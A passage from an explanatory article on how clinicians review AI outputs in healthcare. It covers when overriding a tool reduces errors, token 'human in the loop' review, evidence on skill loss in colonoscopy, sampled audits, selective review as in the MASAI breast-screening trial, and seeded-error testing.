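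Clinicians could still diagnose patients the tool fails to flag, but the lack of an alert may make that less likely. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in ordinary screening may be smaller.

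The argument for override is therefore strongest when a clinician has seen the patient and is reviewing a draft that can't take effect without her approval. It is weak when she knows the case only through the tool, or when the error never appears on a screen.

### When review does more good than harm

Suppose a share *e* of a tool's outputs is wrong. Clinicians correct a share *d* of the wrong ones and spoil a share *f* of the correct ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

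e·d > (1 − e)·f

so the largest share of correct outputs that clinicians can afford to spoil is e·d ÷ (1 − e).

The table gives that limit for three values of *d* from the detection experiments: 16% for junior clinicians looking for hallucinations, 33% for doctors reviewing faulty message drafts, and 82% for unsupported additions to emergency discharge documents.

| Share of errors corrected (*d*) | Limit on *f* if 10% of outputs are wrong | If 3% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
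|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.8% | 0.49% | 0.16% |
| 33% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 82% | 9.1% | 2.5% | 0.83% |

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, clinicians who correct 16% of the errors fix 16, so they break even if they wrongly change 16 of the 900 correct outputs. If only ten are wrong, they fix 1.6 on average and can wrongly change no more than about one in 600 correct outputs, which takes more care than most people can keep up over a long shift.

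The 16% is also an optimistic estimate, because it is based on the assumption that clinicians would have properly corrected every error they noticed. Some of the doctors who edited faulty message drafts left the error in.

The dermatology study of the retrieval system CORA has enough data to test the condition. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%), and the doctors still reached the right answer in 31 of them, so *d* was 34%. They reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *f* was 10.4%. For review to reduce errors, *f* had to be below 4.8%. Review therefore led to 36 more errors than accepting all of CORA's answers would have.

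The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If leaving an error in place is *k* times as harmful as spoiling a correct output, the limit on *f* is *k* times as high. For a tool that suggests drug doses, missing a tenfold overdose may be far worse than making an unnecessary call to the pharmacist. If *k* is 10, clinicians who correct 16% of errors in a tool that is wrong 1% of the time can spoil up to 1.6% of its correct outputs before their overrides do more harm than good.

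The weighting can also be reversed, because a doctor who dismisses a correct warning about kidney function may do more harm than one who follows an unnecessary warning and orders another blood test. A hospital has to choose the weights for each use and measure *f* as well as *d*.

### Review in name only

Critics object that override is often a formality and that the clinician's main function is then to take the blame. Sánchez points out that a clinician can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Xie and colleagues cite research on human-AI teams in which the people tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole got the credit for successes.

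In a small pilot described in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on whether patients were following their treatment. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only about 8% of the content. Yet they saved no time, because they remained responsible for each report and had to check all of it. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox". A hospital that buys such a tool to save time is therefore relying, to some extent, on doctors not checking everything.

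Because clinicians miss errors, a signature shouldn't count as evidence of safety. They still need the power to reject an output, so that a doctor who spots a wrong dose can stop it. Hospitals can make the review more than a formality by measuring what it catches. Sánchez cites an opinion article in the *BMJ* in which Sokol suggests that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected the software's advice, and should have a reason beyond the advice itself. These records would help an investigator later, but they would also add to the paperwork.

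### When the tool is better than the clinician

Override can lower accuracy if the tool is usually right and the clinician often isn't. Sánchez reports scores from the trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The 50 doctors had a median score of 74% with ordinary resources only and 76% when they also had GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The cases were written, so the doctors knew nothing about the patients that GPT-4 didn't. There were only six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over doctors with ordinary resources ran from 2 to 30 percentage points. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other recent work found larger benefits when doctors had AI training or worked with the model more collaboratively, so the failure to benefit from a better model may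 not be permanent.

Even with these caveats, an easy override will probably add errors when a tool is clearly more accurate at a narrow task and the clinician has no information it lacks. It would make more sense to restrict overrides to cases where the clinician can name information the tool didn't have, such as an allergy that isn't in the record.

### Does skill fade?

Override also depends on clinicians staying good at the work the tool does for them. The main warning comes from a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, reviewed by Sánchez, which compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to Scientific American, the researchers think continuous exposure to AI can leave clinicians less motivated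 and less focused. However, a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

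| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after removal differed significantly from its results before AI.

In the Polish study, endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted colonoscopies, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but it offers little reassurance to a hospital that plans to keep its AI and wants its doctors to cope when the system goes down.

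The results also conflict less than they seem to. The odds ratio was 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) for the Polish endoscopists and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced Norwegians. A fall of 11% to 24% in the odds of detection would fit both intervals. Among the less experienced Norwegians, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

Neither study shows whether people who edit AI drafts get worse at writing notes or spotting mistakes in them. The obvious precaution is to have clinicians do some work without AI. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unassisted performance but stresses that nobody has validated them. These audits would have to cover whole departments, because detecting a fall from 28% to 22% with 80% power takes about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period, far more than one doctor is likely to do in a few months.

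### When an audit can replace case-by-case review

Checking every output makes little sense if errors are rare, minor and easy to reverse. Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 routine AI-written reminders a month. A nurse who spends 30 seconds on each will need 83 hours, and at that speed will probably miss many of the errors. If she spends five minutes on each of 500 randomly chosen reminders, she will need 42 hours and can compare every statement with the patient's record. The clinic can use her results to estimate the error rate and pause the tool if the rate passes a set limit.

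Several sources recommend matching review to risk. *Balancing Innovation and Control* proposes guidelines that make human oversight proportionate to potential harm, with people reviewing output in high-stakes uses such as diagnosis, triage and treatment. For AI agents, some proposals that Xie and colleagues review also require actions to be reversible. These are recommendations, not findings, but they are consistent with the arithmetic above.

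Software can do much of the auditing. In *One note in three*, software checked notes from the three scribes and flagged 13,678 possible errors. A filter removed the less important ones, and two AI models from different families then tried to refute the remaining 5,898. In two samples from the 618 that survived, a physician author upheld 20 of 21 and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Omissions affected 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that doctors reported in the live test at the University of California, Davis.

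These checks covered only the errors that the filter and the two models kept. They can't show how many real errors were discarded, so the 618 should be read as a minimum. A safety audit would also need people to search some notes from scratch.

An audit doesn't protect patients whose outputs weren't sampled, and it can miss rare but serious errors. If 500 sampled outputs contain no serious error, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for appointment reminders but not for insulin doses, so the hospital needs a check before each insulin dose, even an imperfect one.

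### Sending only some cases to a person

A hospital can have software select which outputs a clinician reviews, as a middle option between reviewing everything and reviewing a sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the software uses an uncertainty score to select 200 outputs, 60 of which (30%) are wrong. If the clinician corrects 16% of the errors she reviews, she can introduce errors into up to 6.9% of the correct outputs in that batch before review adds more errors than it removes. If she reviewed all 1,000 outputs, that limit would be 1.8%.

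She also has five times as long for each case. Full review at a 16% correction rate fixes 16 of the 100 errors, so selective review does better if she corrects more than 27% of the 60 errors she sees. Nobody reviews the other 40. If the score misses the errors that matter most, such as those the model makes confidently and consistently, selective review will be worse than it appears here.

The best evidence for concentrating human effort comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and most then went to one radiologist, with a second reader only for the riskiest. Sánchez reports the results:

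| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, reading workload fell by 44%. A radiologist still saw every mammogram, so the trial supports cutting back only on the second human reader. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

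For text, the selection could depend on disagreement between checkers. A small test in the cardiology guideline study suggests that requiring approval from both the built-in checker and an independent judge would have intercepted four of five remaining errors, but would also have blocked some good answers. The same two checkers had also both rejected 113 claims that the audit attributed to checker error, so a clinician who received those cases would have had to overrule both.

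### Changing how clinicians review

The simplest aid is to show the source text beside each claim. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. An extract from the record is better than the model's explanation because the model didn't write the extract. But an extract only has to look relevant to be persuasive, as the dermatology study suggested. It also can't reveal what the draft left out, or an error that was already in the record. Software should also show important source passages that the draft doesn't mention.

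Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer has somewhat better support. It keeps their judgement independent, and a study of skin diagnosis found that people deferred less when they formed their own view first. Penda Health clinics in Kenya use a version of this, in which the clinician does the work and the tool flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that key details of the patient's history were missing in 58.9% of visits with the tool and 69.1% without it, while key investigations were missing in 32.9% with it and 36.5% without. The tool made no clear difference to wrong additional diagnoses (12.8% with it and 12.0% without).

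Here the AI does the monitoring and the clinician makes the judgements, which seems a sensible division of labour because software doesn't get tired. With a drafting tool, a doctor could at least note the diagnosis, medicines and plan before opening the draft, then compare the draft with those notes.

A second human reader should help catch more errors, but not twice as many. Two independent reviewers who each catch 33% of errors would together catch 55%, and fewer if the same errors fool both. Both may also introduce errors into correct outputs. According to Becker's Hospital Review, William Small, lead author of the NYU Langone study of hospital summaries, wants users to know that AI "can convince clinicians" that its output is correct. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. A second reader should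 therefore judge the draft before learning what the first reader thought.

Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes that a hospital adds to some drafts to test whether reviewers notice them. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images. There seems to be no published trial of seeded errors in live clinical care. The closest evidence comes from simulation studies such as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which recommends invented cases as a safe way to test how clinicians respond to AI before they use it on patients.

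Simulation is the better place to start, because a seeded error that reviewers miss in a live draft could end up in a real record. If a hospital seeds live drafts, the software must remove every planted error before the note takes effect. If reviewers caught 30 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. Regular seeding might also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, but this is untested.

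Comparing raw drafts with signed versions carries less risk, but the hospital has to keep the drafts. The comparison shows how much clinicians changed, but an auditor has to check both versions against the recording or chart to learn whether the changes were right. Draft errors that are gone from the signed note give *d*, and new errors in the signed note give *f*. General quality scores are a poor substitute. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* notes that a common rating scale for notes lost its validity when emergency departments began using scribes.

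All of this takes time. If a doctor spends five seconds checking each sentence of a 30-sentence note, and sees 25 patients a day, she needs about an hour a day. The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) tells buyers to ask who will review a tool's output, and whether anyone has tested the tool's effect on clinicians' workload. These questions are worth settling before purchase, because if a clinic fills the hour it expects the tool to save, doctors won't have that time for checking. Careful review probably requires time, though the *NEJM AI* trial suggests that time alone isn't enough.

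Finally, someone needs the authority to stop a tool when its errors form a pattern. Dennstädt and colleagues add that this person needs the technical means to do it, and Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to have a substitute workflow ready.

At Duke Health, staff can mark a safety report as involving AI. A clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI team and the tool's named owners then join the investigation. This gives a nurse who keeps dismissing the same wrong alert a way to get it fixed for everyone, though Joyce and colleagues don't report whether the process has reduced harm.
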